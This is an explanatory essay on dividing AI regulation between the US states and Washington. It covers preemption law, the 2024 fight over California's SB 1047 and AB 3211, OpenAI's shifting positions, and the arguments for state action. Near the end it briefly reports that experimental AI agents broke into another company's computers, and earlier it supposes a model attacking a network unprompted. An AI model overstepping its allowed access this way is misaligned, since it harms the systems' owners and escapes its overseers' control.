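# State or federal AI regulation, and whether a state can consistently regulate deepfakes but not catastrophic misuse

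## How power over AI is divided between the states and Washington

In the United States, both the federal government and the states claim the power to regulate artificial intelligence. So far the states have passed most of the laws, on subjects ranging from fake political recordings to the risk that someone uses an AI model to build a biological weapon. The White House, much of the industry and many members of Congress would prefer a single national rule. A common compromise would let the states regulate harms such as deepfakes (AI-made fakes of real people or events) and leave the gravest dangers to the federal government, on the ground that these are matters of national security. Critics call this inconsistent, because a state's deepfake law can bind companies across the country just as its law on dangerous models can.

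### Two governments with different kinds of power

Each state has a general authority, called the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of the people within it. States use this power to inspect restaurants, set building codes, issue medical licences and enact most of the criminal law. The federal Constitution does not have to grant it, so a state may legislate on any subject unless the federal or state constitution or a valid federal law prevents it.

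Congress, by contrast, may act only under powers that the Constitution lists. The important one for regulating business is the power over commerce "among the several States". Courts have read those words broadly since the 1930s, and a company that sells the same AI model to customers in all fifty states is plainly engaged in interstate commerce. Courts also infer from those words a limit on state interference with that commerce, called the dormant Commerce Clause, which applies even where Congress has passed no law. "National security" is shorthand for several federal powers over war, the armed forces and foreign relations, and the Constitution has no clause by that name.

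State and federal powers over AI overlap. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) offers a rule of thumb that a state's case is strongest on purely local matters of health, safety or welfare, and Washington's is strongest on interstate commerce or other federal concerns such as national security. Bullock, who writes for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, does not think the rule settles much. Airport noise, for example, is a local nuisance of the kind towns have always regulated, but it is also a by-product of interstate travel. A few years after the invention of the airplane, when modern airports did not exist, nobody could have assigned it to one government or the other. Courts, Congress, federal agencies and local governments worked out an answer over decades.

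Electricity regulation took a similar path. In the 1880s a generator had to be within a few miles of its customers, so cities regulated electricity, and from 1907 states began to take over. Once power lines crossed state borders, courts struck down state rules on interstate sales, and in 1935 Congress gave a federal agency authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. The boundary moved because the technology changed, and Bullock's main argument is that nobody should expect to draw the boundary for AI in a single attempt.

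### How federal law displaces state law

Article VI of the Constitution makes valid federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so it overrides conflicting state law, regardless of which law came first or is wiser. This is called preemption, and it can happen in three ways.

Congress can preempt state law in the text of a statute, which lawyers call express preemption. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services", so Illinois cannot cap the fare from Chicago to Denver. Illinois can still make an airline pay for damaged luggage because, as Bullock notes, the Act did not displace state law on that subject. The reach of express preemption depends on the wording of the clause, so much of the fighting over AI preemption is about wording.

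Field preemption applies without such a clause, when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that courts conclude it left the states no room. For example, a state may not write its own radiation-safety standards for a nuclear reactor. But courts tend to define the field narrowly. In the 1970s California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983 because it accepted that California's concern was economic. The same ban would have failed if the state had given radiation safety as its reason.

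Conflict preemption applies when nobody can obey both a state law and a federal one. In a 1963 case about avocados, the Supreme Court gave the hypothetical example of a federal rule that forbade growers to pick any avocado with more than 7 percent oil and a California rule that barred any with less than 8 percent. No avocado headed for California could satisfy both, so California's rule would fall. In the real case, growers could comply with both the federal and state rules, and California's survived the challenge. Courts also find a conflict when people can obey both laws but the state law would defeat the purpose of the federal one. This second test gives judges much more discretion, because they first have to decide what the federal law's purpose was.

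A federal agency's rules can also preempt state law if a statute authorises them. A president's executive order instructs the executive branch, and it cannot override a state law without statutory authority.

### Floors, ceilings and the moratorium

Preemption can leave states a lot of room or none. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so employers must pay at least $7.25 an hour, but a state may require $15. A federal ceiling forbids states from setting stricter or different rules.

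Congress has set a federal ceiling on state rules for both food labels and car emissions. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a history for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, recounts that many states were considering their own nutrition-labelling bills in the late 1980s. Food manufacturers feared having to follow many different rules and asked Congress for one national standard. Congress wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change. For car emissions, Congress overrode state rules in 1967 but let California, which had regulated first, apply for a waiver.

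A federal ceiling on state rules can also be very low. Vermont passed a law in 2014 that required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a statute that barred such state requirements and replaced them with a far weaker federal standard. People who argue about preemption in the abstract tend to overlook how strong the federal standard is. A safety advocate might gladly accept the ceiling in the nutrition-label bargain but oppose the one that overrode Vermont's law.

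A moratorium goes further, barring state regulation without putting a federal rule in its place. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill containing a moratorium that would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI. As the bill advanced, the moratorium's backers renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, tied it to federal broadband money and added exceptions, including one for "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that treat AI like any other technology. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1.

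Bullock calls the measure unprecedented, and the comparison with airlines supports this. The 1978 Act was also deregulatory, but it covered fares, routes and services in an industry that governments had regulated for decades, while the AI measure covered nearly everything. Bullock argues that if Congress had done the same to electricity in its early years, federal officials would have ended up licensing electricians and deciding which towns should bury their power lines.

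A moratorium also faces a constitutional difficulty. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that, under a Supreme Court ruling, Congress may not simply forbid states to legislate in a field. It must also create a federal scheme that regulates the private actors involved. It is unclear how much this would hinder a moratorium. The Court has treated the airline statute as valid because it gives airlines a federal right to set their own fares, and a careful drafter might give AI companies a similar right.

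### Frontier models, deepfakes and catastrophic misuse

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the strongest model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them. California's 2025 law sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. Spending is another measure. A statement from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, praises his House bill on frontier models for tying coverage to a developer's spending on AI research and development. Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026), an Associated Press report of 4 December, describes frontier models as solving complex, multistep problems independently and writing their own internal code.

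A deepfake is an image, audio recording or video made or altered with AI that falsely appears to show a real person or event. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. A political consultant from Louisiana had commissioned it. New Hampshire prosecuted the consultant under state law, and a jury acquitted him. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for the same calls. Both governments acted on a fraud that began outside New Hampshire, even though defrauding one state's voters is a textbook state matter.

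States have passed many laws on deepfakes. According to a count that Fu and Phillips-Robins cite, 22 states passed laws in 2024 against AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, and 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure.

Catastrophic misuse is the use of an AI model to cause mass casualties or very large damage. For example, someone with no training in microbiology might get step-by-step help from a model in growing a dangerous pathogen and then release it in an airport. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) lists a biological weapons attack, a power outage and a large-scale hack as the catastrophes that state laws are meant to prevent. Misuse requires a human user with a harmful purpose, so a model that attacks a computer network without anyone's instruction is a different problem, though a law on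 frontier models may well cover both.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, but it has passed narrower ones. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made deepfakes. So the usual compromise does not describe the current division of power.

AB 3211, a California bill on labelling AI-made media, stalled in August 2024, and the next month Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on extreme risks from AI. The moratorium failed in July 2025. Later that year California and New York enacted laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and in December President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft in June 2026, according to Roll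 Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced a reworked version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. A Senate draft followed in September, and it would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November.

The new majority takes over in January 2027. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act within the first few months, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and a narrower preemption clause. This is one journalist's forecast from the morning after an election, and Trump would still have to sign the bill. But the division of authority over AI between the states and Washington could change.

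The FRONTIER Act puts the compromise into a bill. Public Knowledge, a consumer-advocacy group, opposed the June draft, warning that it would keep states from making even light rules on transparency and evaluation. According to a statement on Capitol Releases, the July version preempts state law only on the catastrophic risks that the federal scheme addresses. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchasing. Scholars who distrust sweeping preemption think a roughly similar split makes sense. Bullock thinks Washington would ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI development. Fu and Phillips-Robins find the case for federal rules strongest in that area and consider national security risks an obvious place to begin.

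If its preemption clause is valid, Congress may displace state law on catastrophic risk and leave state deepfake laws in place simply because that arrangement had the votes to pass. Supporters of the compromise defend it on two other grounds: catastrophic misuse is a matter of national security, and one state should not set the rules for an industry that serves the whole country. One difficulty with the first reason is that the states' police power exists to protect life and safety, and a pathogen released in an airport threatens both far more than a faked phone call does. The second reason seems to count against deepfake laws too, whenever a company finds it easier to change its product everywhere than in one state. It therefore remains unclear what principle would let a state act against deepfakes but not against catastrophic misuse.

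## The 2024 dispute over two California bills

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from frontier models, arguing that such models were a federal matter. Within a week it supported AB 3211, another California bill, which covered deepfakes and other AI-made media. That bill's effects would also have spread far beyond the state. The charge of inconsistency is easiest to examine in this case because one company took both positions in writing.

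### What the bills would have required

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and passed a computing threshold adapted from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It also covered modified versions of those models if the modification cost more than $10 million. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, sets out the main duties. A developer had to write a safety protocol, publish it with sensitive parts removed, and take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling a "critical harm". Before using or releasing a model, it had to assess whether the model could cause such a harm. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents, and be able to shut down any model it controlled. The attorney general could sue violators, but could seek civil penalties only in limited circumstances, such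 as after harm to people or property.

The bill defined "critical harm" narrowly. According to Lessig (2024), in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, the definition covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cost more than $500 million. It also covered mass casualties or damage on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight. This last case doesn't require a malicious user, so the bill went somewhat beyond catastrophic misuse.

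The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The Senate then approved the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

AB 3211, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, covered images, audio and video, though an earlier draft had also covered text. Companies of any size that offered AI image generators and similar tools had to attach provenance data to the output, meaning information in the file that records its AI origin, and give the public a way to detect that data. Websites that host AI models could not offer models that had no way to mark their output. Large social media, messaging, advertising and search platforms, with a threshold of 2 million monthly users in California, had to scan content and tell viewers its origin, or that the origin was unknown. Campus Technology's *California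 AI Watermarking Bill Garners OpenAI Support* (2024) notes that the bill covered everything from harmless memes to political deepfakes.

The Assembly passed AB 3211 by 62 votes to 0, but the bill stalled in the Senate when the session ended on 31 August. It would have bound far more companies than SB 1047, which covered only models that a handful of companies could afford to train.

### OpenAI's two letters

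In its letter to Wiener of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 on two main grounds, one of which was national security. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who signed the letter, wrote that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks belong with federal bodies with the expertise to handle them. He named the National Security Council, the Commerce Department, and the defence and intelligence agencies. Few people have this expertise, and Kwon argued that states would dilute it by competing with the federal government to hire them.

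His other argument was economic. He wrote that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and that a single federal framework would help the United States keep its lead over China. He also warned that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

Near the end, Kwon wrote that states could write "targeted AI policies" on deepfakes and bias in hiring, and help build data centres and power plants. He did not explain why deepfakes are a matter for the states. In the next paragraph he compared AI with the telephone and the internet, which the federal government mainly regulates, and wrote that AI "needs to be regulated in the same way". Taken literally, that comparison would put deepfakes under federal regulation too.

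Kwon also wrote to Wicks in support of AB 3211, as Tong (2024) reported on 26 August in *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content*. OpenAI considered transparency about the origin of content important, especially in an election year. Kwon argued that new technology and standards could help people "avoid confusion between human-generated and photorealistic AI-generated content". These reasons for labelling AI-made media apply equally to a federal law, so they do not explain why California should be the one to require it. If anything, the election argument favours a federal law, since a fake video of a presidential candidate can mislead voters in every state.

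### Mowshowitz's objection

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and supported SB 1047, compared the two positions that same week. He agreed with OpenAI that a federal law would be better and called this one of the best criticisms of the bill. But he did not expect Congress to pass anything similar soon, so he wanted California to go ahead. He would have welcomed a federal law that replaced California's.

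He considered AB 3211 just as much a national law in state form as SB 1047, because it would have imposed its rules on everyone, including outside California. Anyone who rejects SB 1047 because California should not make rules for the whole country must therefore also reject AB 3211, and a company that supports AB 3211 has accepted that California may make such rules.

Mowshowitz considered one way to reconcile OpenAI's positions, which is that OpenAI might mean that biological and nuclear harms threaten national security and deepfakes do not. He granted that a person could say this and plainly thought little of it, but he did not refute it. He was also confident that the federal government would deal with deepfakes if it had to, and thought that acting slightly too late would do little lasting damage. That does not hold for an engineered pandemic, so on this view a state has more reason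 to move early on catastrophic misuse than on deepfakes. The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed eight months later, partly bears out his confidence.

Mowshowitz also asked whether OpenAI would support SB 1047 if Congress took it up word for word, changing only which government enforced it. Federal bodies such as the Justice Department and the AI Safety Institute, which tested frontier models, would take over the duties the bill gave to California's officials. If OpenAI would not support that version, he argued, then state authority was not its real objection. He was suspicious because Kwon had written four pages without naming a provision that would have bad consequences.

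In his letter, Kwon listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. One backed the AI Safety Institute, one widened researchers' access to computing, and one funded AI education. None would have required a developer to test a model or publish a safety plan, so OpenAI's support for them does not show that it would have accepted SB 1047's requirements if Congress had imposed them.

A company that opposed a federal copy of the rule would show that it objects to the rule itself, but it could still honestly believe that a state is the wrong government to make it.

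Mowshowitz also offered three explanations for OpenAI's support of AB 3211. The company might have hoped that Newsom would sign the milder bill and veto the stricter one. It might have wanted a competitive advantage, since it had built but not released an accurate watermark for AI-written text, though this explanation is weak because by then the bill no longer applied to text. Or it might have thought AB 3211 was a good bill.

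### Replies from Wiener, Lofgren and Newsom

Wiener made a similar complaint about Kwon's letter, saying that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He called the prediction that companies would leave California a "tired argument", because the bill applied to any company that served Californians, wherever it was headquartered (Fortune, 2024).

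This answers the threat of relocation well, but it also confirms that the bill reached beyond California. A developer in Texas could escape it only by giving up customers in the country's most populous state. Wiener did not see this as a defect, because in his view Congress had neglected technology for decades and California had to step in. Kohler reports that Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that preempted his own.

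Anthropic, a rival developer that SB 1047 would also have covered, was closer to Wiener's position. It thought serious misuse might be only one to three years away and doubted that Congress would deal with the danger adequately. It gave the amended bill measured support. Both companies took the danger seriously, but they disagreed about whether to wait for federal action.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had written to Wiener on 7 August. Kwon quoted her in OpenAI's letter, but her argument differed from the company's. She argued that the science of AI safety was too immature to support legal duties and that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and modify (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also thought the bill concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and ignored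 "demonstrable" ones such as nonconsensual deepfakes.

Lofgren argued in the letter that governments should regulate harms for which they have evidence. That principle would favour a deepfake law over SB 1047, but it would count just as much against a federal copy of SB 1047. She did not argue in the letter that the subject belonged to Congress, and added only after the veto that this was "an issue that should be handled at the federal level", according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

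Wiener replied to Lofgren that California usually takes up one problem per bill. He listed several other pending bills, including ones on sexual deepfakes and deceptive election media, and added that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 opposed those as well. Lessig compared Lofgren's complaint to rejecting a bill on wildfires because it does nothing about floods. On the question of evidence, he pointed out that nobody claimed AI had already caused mass casualties, since the bill was meant to prevent them.

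Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but rejected OpenAI's main argument. In his veto message, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full in his newsletter, thezvi, Newsom disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. "A California-only approach may well be warranted", he wrote, especially if Congress did not act. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power and ignored how people used them. He argued that a small model running something critical could be as dangerous as a large one, and that the bill would burden large models even when they did something trivial.

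In the same message, Newsom called the legislature's bills on deepfakes and other current risks "thoughtful" and noted that he had signed over a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days. These included the election deepfake bills on Wiener's list. Newsom therefore followed the usual compromise by signing the deepfake laws and vetoing the catastrophe law. But his stated reason was about the difference between regulating models and regulating their uses, and he explicitly left room for a state law on catastrophic risk.

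Mowshowitz did not believe that reason. He argued that a broader bill than SB 1047 would have met even more resistance from industry and from Newsom himself. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which supports this doubt because that frontier-model law also uses a computing threshold. But Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice when he vetoed SB 1047, and he had their report by the time he signed SB 53.

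### The argument in numbered steps

Nobody in the dispute set out the position that Mowshowitz attacked as a complete argument. Pieced together from OpenAI's letters and the replies to them, it runs as follows:

1. National security is a matter for the federal government.
2. Catastrophic misuse of frontier models is a national security harm.
3. Deepfakes are not a national security harm.
4. State laws that bind the whole country are objectionable.
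5. So states may regulate deepfakes but may not regulate catastrophic misuse.

For the argument to work, Premise 1 has to mean that national security is *only* a federal matter. Hardly anyone denies that the federal government leads on it, but if it merely leads, the states keep some share of the work, and it does not follow that they must leave catastrophic misuse alone. For example, a terrorist who releases nerve gas in a Chicago station also commits murder under Illinois law, and Chicago's police and firefighters will get there first.

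The conclusion that states may regulate deepfakes also requires a premise missing from the list, that states may act on harms that are not matters of national security. The police power gives them that authority unless another limit applies.

Premise 4, the objection to state laws that bind the country, could be such a limit. The first three premises would support the conclusion without it. It comes from the economic half of Kwon's letter, where it makes the case against SB 1047 look stronger, but it also counts against AB 3211, which is a problem for the argument. A company in Seattle that runs an image generator, for example, has to mark a picture when the picture is created, and cannot know then whether a user in Ohio will post it where a Californian sees it. The simplest course is to mark every picture, so people in Ohio get California's labels too. If a state may not impose its rules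 on Ohio in this way, AB 3211 fails along with SB 1047.

A defender of the compromise can drop premise 4 and rely on national security alone, but that means giving up the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. Or the defender can treat out-of-state reach as a drawback that a good enough reason outweighs. But then it is hard to see why preventing confusion over a fake picture would be a good enough reason when preventing a mass poisoning is not. A narrower version of premise 4 would object only to state laws that conflict with one another. That version alone would not rule out either bill, since a company can comply with one strict state by following its rule everywhere.

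### What "coherent" means

A person can coherently assign deepfake laws to one level of government and catastrophic-misuse laws to another if they base the division on a principle and apply that principle to every case.

The principle that no state may make rules for the whole country cannot justify supporting AB 3211 while opposing SB 1047, because it applies to both bills. The principle that no state may legislate on national security does distinguish them, at least if deepfakes are never a security matter. But anyone who relies on that principle must also apply it when it is inconvenient. If a foreign intelligence service flooded Pennsylvania with fake videos before an election, for example, they would have to explain why Pennsylvania may legislate against those videos or concede that it may not.

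A position can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, a rule that states may regulate only harms people can see on a screen would allow the California bill on deepfakes and exclude the one on catastrophic misuse, but no one should adopt it.

Coherence is also different from sincerity. A lobbyist may make a coherent argument about national security for a client who really wants to avoid all regulation, and the client's motive doesn't weaken the argument. A voter may sincerely hold conflicting positions, such as supporting both AB 3211 and a ban on state laws with national effects, because they have never compared the two.

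Mowshowitz's criticism mixes these questions. His point about reach concerns coherence, and it rebuts the complaint about a patchwork. His test of whether OpenAI would accept a federal SB 1047 concerns sincerity. A refusal would have embarrassed the company but would not have changed the strength of the national security argument.

### OpenAI's position since 2024

OpenAI took a softer line a year later. In a letter to Newsom dated 11 August 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models. He did not ask the state to stay out of frontier safety. He argued that tests requiring sensitive information and national security expertise were possible only under national frameworks. In a post the next day, OpenAI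 (2025) repeated its warning about a patchwork and called for California to create "a national model for other states to follow".

The European option fits poorly with Kwon's 2024 argument. If American security agencies are responsible for handling the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons, signing a European code should not be enough to satisfy California.

By 2026 OpenAI was supporting state bills aimed at catastrophic harm. In April it backed an Illinois bill on developers' liability for such harm, though experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was markedly weak. OpenAI's policy agenda of 3 June (OpenAI, 2026) still called frontier safety "a national security and public safety issue". Yet the company supported three state measures on frontier models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It wanted Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive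 federal framework was in place.

OpenAI calls this strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws and Congress later adopts the result. In July, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states could create "a de facto national standard" this way. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three measures have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement. So OpenAI now welcomes state rules that bind the whole country, provided they match. This is the narrower version of premise 4, and it removes both the clash over AB 3211 and the objection to SB 1047's reach.

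Lehane's one remaining limit was that states should not "manage significant national security risks" or carry out highly technical reviews, which he left to federal experts with access to classified systems. He wanted states to require incident reports, independent audits and published safety frameworks with risk assessments, all of which SB 1047 would have required. The bill would also have imposed a duty of reasonable care, a shutdown capability and identity checks on customers of large computing clusters, but OpenAI now recommends to state legislatures much of what it opposed in 2024.

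In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The request followed OpenAI's own security incidents, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On 9 September the company endorsed four more California bills. One of them, AB 1864, would require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders to guard against AI-enabled biological threats. Lehane (2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*) admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four bills, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities.

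AB 1864 is a state bill about biological weapons, the kind of subject Kwon had reserved for the federal government. It can still fit OpenAI's new position because it tells companies to follow federal screening standards, so California would be enforcing federal experts' judgment. The new position is arguably coherent, but it is no longer the compromise in the numbered argument. It divides the work by task and time, with federal agencies testing the models and states allowed to require disclosure and audits until Congress acts. In 2024, Kwon made no exception in case Congress did nothing. He relied heavily on Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

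OpenAI has also partly answered Mowshowitz's test. In September 2026 it endorsed independent audits under the FRONTIER Act, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports. SB 1047 had also required audits. The endorsement is some evidence of what OpenAI would have accepted in 2024, but it came two years later, when models were much stronger.

There is another reason to question OpenAI's sincerity. In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) contrasts the company's support for state laws with the fact that its president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a super PAC (a political fund with no spending limit) that wants Congress to preempt those laws. OpenAI also wants preemption eventually, but only once a federal safety framework exists. Brockman's donations contradict that policy if the super PAC would accept preemption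 without that framework.

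## The case for letting states regulate AI

OpenAI now supports state laws on frontier models until Congress passes its own, which makes sense only if states can do something useful in the meantime. Defenders of state regulation give four reasons to think they can: a state has to protect its own residents, Congress has not acted, differences between states' rules show what works, and state officials answer to the people AI harms. Some of these reasons support a state law on catastrophic misuse much better than others.

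### Protecting a state's own residents

If a product can injure people in Ohio, Ohio has a reason to regulate it, wherever the manufacturer is based. States regulate unsafe toys and contaminated food for this reason. The same argument for regulating AI has three premises: a state owes the people within it protection from serious harm, AI can seriously harm them, and state law can reduce that harm.

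Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises. Whether the third holds depends on the type of harm. If a student in Cleveland makes fake nude images of a classmate, Ohio can prosecute them. But if someone uses an AI model to make a pathogen and releases it in Denver, the outbreak might reach Cleveland within days, and Ohio would have nobody to arrest. To prevent the attack, Ohio would have to influence how developers test and release their models, which would affect people in every other state.

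In testimony to a House subcommittee, Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, argues that states should be free to protect people where they use AI, but that the federal government should oversee the development of frontier models (*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, 2025). His main example is biological weapons, which AI has made easier to build while defences have lagged. He concludes that defence against them must be a national effort and that state laws should not obstruct it.

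The size of the danger gives the federal government a reason to act, but states such as Ohio still have a reason to act too. Frazier lists "contagions" alongside wars and economic collapse as emergencies for which the founders wanted a strong national government. Yet states have imposed quarantines since before the Constitution, and governors ordered most of the closures during the Covid-19 pandemic. Both levels of government would also have to respond to an epidemic that began with an AI model. A state can also take precautions, such as requiring DNA synthesis companies within its borders to screen their orders. A state's duty to protect its residents therefore covers catastrophic misuse as well as deepfakes, although a small state acting alone can do far less about a pathogen than about a fake image.

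### When Congress does not act

The second argument is that some AI harms need a legal response now, Congress has not supplied one, and a state may therefore act until it does. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach made this argument in October 2026, when he and three colleagues announced lawsuits against OpenAI. He called it "foolish" to wait for Congress, saying that members had submitted more than 150 bills on AI and that most had not even had a committee vote (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

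Frazier rejects the last step. He argues that the founders abandoned the Articles of Confederation, the country's weak first constitution, partly because states kept interfering in national affairs. He cites Alexander Hamilton's complaint that state experiments undermined uniformity in trade and diplomacy. Frazier argues that the new Constitution made the federal government alone responsible for matters that affect the country's economic and political stability, and that frontier AI is one of them. If so, Congress's failure to deal with it does not entitle the states to do so. Otherwise each state would decide the limits of its own power, and fifty states doing this would at best produce "jurisdictional squabbles".

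This is right about powers that belong only to the federal government. If Washington failed to negotiate a treaty with Canada, Vermont could not sign one instead. But the Constitution expressly forbids states to make treaties or coin money, and it does not expressly forbid them to regulate dangerous products. On most subjects within Congress's reach, states may also legislate until a federal law displaces theirs, as long as they respect the dormant Commerce Clause. Frazier cites no court decision to support his inference that states may not act when the federal government is silent. His footnote on this point names a law professor, Mark Rosen, who takes the opposite view.

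Congress's silence is also hard to interpret. The Senate voted almost unanimously against the moratorium in 2025, so it is difficult to argue that Congress wanted no one to regulate AI. But a stalled safety bill doesn't prove that Congress neglected the issue. Some members may have concluded, as Representative Lofgren did about SB 1047, that the science was too immature for legal duties. Kobach does not allow for this possibility, though he also suspects that many in Congress are unwilling to restrain AI companies.

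The argument that states should regulate because Congress has not no longer applies once Congress acts, which is awkward for the usual compromise. Congress has legislated on sexual deepfakes, in the Take It Down Act, but has not required developers to guard against catastrophic misuse. As of December 2026, congressional inaction is therefore a better reason for a state to regulate catastrophic misuse than to regulate sexual deepfakes. It still supports state laws on other deepfakes, such as fake campaign videos. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the argument would no longer support state laws on the risks the Act covers.

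### Learning from different rules

In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". The argument for AI is that nobody yet knows which rules work, so states will try different ones and other governments can copy the successes. Fu and Phillips-Robins accept this reasoning for rules that require developers to disclose information. They think federal transparency rules would be a sensible start, but they see some value in state experiments for now.

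Colorado offers a partial test. In 2024 it passed the country's only comprehensive AI law, covering systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a school place or medical care. Developers had to document their systems and take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. This was a large change because discrimination law usually holds the employer or landlord responsible, and only after discrimination has happened. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill. Texas narrowed its bill until it mainly confirmed that existing anti-discrimination law applies to AI, banned intentional violations of constitutional rights and required state agencies to disclose their use of AI. Colorado postponed the start of its law to June 2026.

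Colorado's law had not yet applied to anyone, so other states were reacting to predictions and complaints about it. To learn whether a rule works, a legislature has to wait for results and compare them with those of a state that did something else.

Researchers can compare deepfake laws across states. If one state makes it a crime to create fake sexual images and another lets victims sue, they can check a few years later which victims got the images taken down faster. Catastrophic misuse is much harder to study this way. Five years without a biological attack would be weak evidence that a law worked, since there might have been no attack anyway. A developer also tests a model once and sells the same model in every state, so Nevada cannot serve as a comparison for California. And if a state's law failed, people outside the state could die, whereas Brandeis assumed that a state's experiment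 would not endanger the rest of the country.

A defender can reply that states would still learn about procedures. They could see whether outside auditors find faults that a company missed, and whether incident reports reach officials in time to be useful. Audits and reports happen often enough to study without waiting for a disaster. Frazier opposes state rules for frontier models, but he usefully advises states to review their laws after passing them, add expiry dates and commission frequent independent evaluations. Still, evidence about audits and reports is less valuable than evidence about which rule prevents attacks, so the laboratory argument is considerably stronger for deepfakes than for catastrophic misuse.

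### What electricity and aviation show

Bullock cites the history of electricity as a reason to let states regulate AI first. Cities and then states did most of the regulating until Congress passed the Federal Power Act in 1935, and about half of American homes already had power by 1925.

A series of fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft, which flew under separate rules, led Congress to create the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958 and put the nation's airspace under one set of federal rules. Even the 1978 law that barred states from regulating airline fares and routes left in place state laws on airport zoning, the duties of airport security staff and driving airplanes on public highways.

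Bullock finds the same pattern in railroads, nuclear power, telecommunications and the internet. Congress usually displaced particular kinds of state law after deciding on a federal policy of its own. This is good evidence for his warning against drawing the boundary between state and federal authority in a single attempt. Electricity also reached half the country's homes under state rules, which counts against the fear that an important industry cannot grow under them.

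The history does not show that this gradual method was the best available. Passengers died before Congress unified the rules of the air. The country could tolerate learning from plane crashes, and from house fires caused by bad wiring, because each one killed a limited number of people. Deepfakes usually do limited harm too, but a successful biological attack might kill too many people for the country to tolerate learning that way.

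Nuclear power is the closest of Bullock's examples to catastrophic misuse, and the federal government took the lead there much earlier. Soon after the Second World War, Congress created a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, to both promote and regulate the technology, because it considered federal expertise essential. States later won a say over the economics of nuclear plants but not over radiation safety. If history is a guide, there is some reason to treat the gravest AI risks as a federal matter from the start.

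AI is also moving faster than the older technologies did. About fifty years passed between the first electrified homes and the Federal Power Act. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and less than four years later its experimental AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into another company's computers. Bullock concedes that a polarised Congress may find it harder to pass a series of narrow preemption laws than it did in the twentieth century, and that early state rules can become entrenched before anyone corrects them. Both points strengthen the case for early preemption by Congress, but neither justifies a moratorium.

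### The cost of a patchwork

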